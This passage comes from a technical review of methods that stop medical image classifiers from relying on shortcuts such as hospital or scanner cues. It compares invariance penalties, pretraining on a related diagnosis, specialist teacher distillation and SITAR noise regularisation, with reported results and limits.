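Moyer and colleagues suggest using such a code to predict disease independently of the scanner, but their experiment does not test this. Everyone in the study was scanned on every machine, so knowing which scanner was used gave no information about the person.

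### What is lost when site and disease go together

If a code Z is independent of the site C, it can tell us about the diagnosis Y only what the site does not:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y|C) ≤ H(Y|C)

In the invented two-hospital example, H(Y|C) is 0.47 bits when the hospital's tag matches the diagnosis 90% of the time and 0.29 bits when it matches 95% of the time. With a perfect match it is zero, so a code that contained no information about the site would contain none about the disease.

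Requiring a code to be fully independent of the hospital can penalise it for recording the correct medical sign. A code that records only the white patch in the lungs still carries 0.17 bits about the hospital, because patients at hospital A are more likely to have pneumonia and therefore a patch. To make the code independent of the hospital, training would have to distort its record of the patch.

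Developers can avoid this by rebalancing the data or by applying the penalty separately to sick and healthy patients. The derivation for separate penalties is the same, except that the decoder also receives the diagnosis. The code that records the patch then has no penalty for revealing the hospital, because the patch is equally common at both hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis. But if all the patients at one hospital are sick and all those at the other are healthy, this penalty is zero for every code, including one that records only the hospital.

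COVID-19 datasets assembled from separate sources come close to this case. Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification*, penalised networks for learning features that identified the dataset an X-ray came from. The penalty raised the AUROC on unseen data by up to 13 points and worked better than hiding everything outside the lungs or evening out the images' contrast.

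This seems to conflict with DeGrave and colleagues' warning that such methods fail when source and diagnosis coincide. Perhaps the two did not coincide completely in all the pooled data, or the networks did not become fully independent of the source and so kept some signs of disease. The 13 points are also a best case, so they do not show what a developer should normally expect.

### Learning the features somewhere else

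Another approach is for a network to learn its features from data where the shortcut does not work. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested this with 1,296 patients whose lungs had suddenly stopped supplying enough oxygen. The target diagnosis was heart failure, and the team selected training data in which patients with heart failure were disproportionately 63 or older, a link that was absent from the test data.

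They first trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise pneumonia, using data in which age and pneumonia were not linked. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on the skewed data to recognise heart failure. The final layer could only reweight the 1,024 features the network had learned for pneumonia.

Standard training on the skewed data gave an AUROC of 66% (95% confidence interval 54% to 77%), and the two-stage method gave 84% (73% to 92%). The intervals overlap slightly because the test set was small. The improvement is still notable, because the final layer was trained on the same skewed data and nothing explicitly prevented it from using age.

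The frozen network's features may still encode age. Glocker and colleagues could recover race even from networks trained only on everyday photographs. The method probably works because making age easy to read from the features does not help with the pneumonia task, while signs such as fluid in the lungs are useful for both diagnoses.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, also began with cleaner data, but for the same diagnosis. They trained a "teacher" network on the 20% of images that did not contain the shortcut, then trained a "student" network on the 80% that did.

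1. Attach a probe for the diagnosis to several layers of the trained teacher.
2. Attach similar probes to the student, and retrain them after each pass through its data.
3. Train the student to predict the labels while keeping the probabilities from its probes and final layer close to the teacher's.

The probes on early layers penalise a student network if its predictions become confident at much earlier layers than its teacher's. This happens when a network relies on noise across the whole image.

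Boland and colleagues planted noise or a small square in chest X-rays and skin images. They compared the share of sick patients that the network detected in images where the cue fitted the training pattern with the share in images where it did not. The table gives the difference in percentage points when the cue matched the diagnosis in 95% of the student's images.

| Method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
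|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.9 | 91.2 | 95.9 | 86.1 |
| GroupDRO | 98.6 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 80.0 |
| JTT | 98.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 79.3 |
| CutMix | 97.5 | 32.5 | 92.2 | 31.1 |
| Specialist teacher | 37.2 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 |

The square was in a fixed position in these tests. CutMix often covers or moves a square but cannot do the same to noise that fills the picture. The teacher reduced the gap for both cues, even when the cue matched the diagnosis in all of the student's images. In that case, ERM's gap on X-rays was 100 points for either cue, and the teacher reduced it to 37.7 for noise and 7.9 for the square.

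No method that only reweights the student's data could have done this, because that data contained no conflicting images to give more weight to. But the comparison is uneven, because the teacher's clean images contain information about the disease that the reweighting methods did not have, and because Boland and colleagues did not tune the competing methods for these datasets.

### Adding noise where the label is easiest to read

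In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) proposed SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization), which requires no record of the shortcut and no clean images. It assumes that the numbers in a code that describe the shortcut are the ones most strongly correlated with the label.

SITAR first trains a variational autoencoder with a strong KL penalty, which encourages each number in the code to describe a separate property of the image. For each number j it calculates v_j, the absolute correlation with the label. It then adds noise in proportion:

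noisy z_j = z_j + α v_j e_j

Here e_j is a standard normal random number and α sets the overall strength. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy code and give nearly the same output as it does without the extra noise. The autoencoder and the classifier learn together, and SITAR recalculates the correlations for each batch of images.

For small α, this amounts to a penalty on how strongly the classifier responds to each number, weighted by v_j². In a set of coloured digits, the number that described colour had a correlation of 0.72 with the label, so its weight would be about 52 times that of a number with a correlation of 0.1.

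A VIB distributes its noise in nearly the opposite way, keeping it low in numbers that help to predict the label and letting it obscure the rest. When Pal and colleagues added equal noise to every number instead, accuracy on digits with reversed colours did not improve. This shows that the direction of the noise mattered, not just its presence, although fixed, equal noise is not the same as a VIB.

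When colour matched the label in every training image, SITAR still scored 70.3% with the colours reversed, while ERM scored zero. When colour was uninformative, so there was no shortcut to suppress, SITAR scored 69.9%, about 4 points below ERM's 73.8%.

The evidence from medical images is much weaker. On Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of microscope images of tissue, Pal and colleagues trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from two others. SITAR classified 83.3% of the test images correctly and ERM 81.6%. This 1.7-point difference is smaller than the 2.1 points by which SITAR's score varied between runs. Average accuracy at new hospitals also doesn't show whether the classifier had stopped using the tissue stain.

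SITAR's assumption fails if the disease is easier to read than the shortcut. For example, if a fracture sign matches the diagnosis 95% of the time and a scanner cue matches it 90% of the time, the fracture sign gets more noise. The classifier can then become less sensitive to the disease and more dependent on the scanner cue.

Chroma-VAE discards the part of the code that collects the shortcut, and its usual final classifier compares each image with its nearest neighbours. Pal and colleagues also found that its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced this classifier with logistic regression or a small network. They argue that the remaining code still contains the shortcut on a smaller scale, which has little effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier but can be magnified by a classifier with adjustable weights. On Camelyon17-WILDS, Chroma-VAE scored 74.5%, well below ERM.

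### Shortcuts that nobody listed

The methods require different knowledge in advance, and this largely determines which unlisted shortcuts they can affect.

| Method | What developers need beforehand | Effect on an unlisted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | The shortcut's value for every training image, and some images in which it conflicts with the diagnosis | None by design, and it may strengthen a cue that the repeated images share |
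| Adversarial training, distance correlation, MINE | The shortcut's value for every training image | Little, unless the cue is a trace of the listed variable |
| Decoder that receives the site | The site of every training image | Can remove traces of the site, but not cues that vary within a site |
| Pretraining on a related diagnosis | A related task without the shortcut | Can weaken it if it does not help with the related task |
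| Specialist teacher | A small set of images without the shortcut | Can weaken it if the teacher's images do not contain it |
| SITAR | No shortcut labels, but the shortcut must be the cue most correlated with the diagnosis | Can weaken it if this assumption holds |

A listed variable can cover more than one visible cue. If developers record the hospital, they don't have to know whether a metal tag, the contrast or the grain identifies it, because a penalty on hospital information applies to all three. But the penalty would not remove a difference between two wards of the same hospital.

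Data can also be cleaned only of the shortcuts its makers know about. Boland and colleagues added the shortcuts themselves, so they knew the teacher's images did not contain them. But their X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and real CheXpert images can show chest drains. If drains predict the diagnosis in the teacher's images too, the teacher can pass that shortcut on to the student. Pretraining has a similar weakness. If doctors use portable X-ray machines for the sickest patients, use of a portable machine may predict both pneumonia and heart failure, and the first task would then teach the network to recognise portable images.

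Müller and Berens studied one known shortcut at a time and caution that a network may start using another when it can no longer use the first. The *Whac-A-Mole* experiments on pictures of cars showed that the resulting errors can be large. Correcting for a listed variable at one hospital can also fail at others, where Yang and colleagues found that networks that had been fair became unfair.
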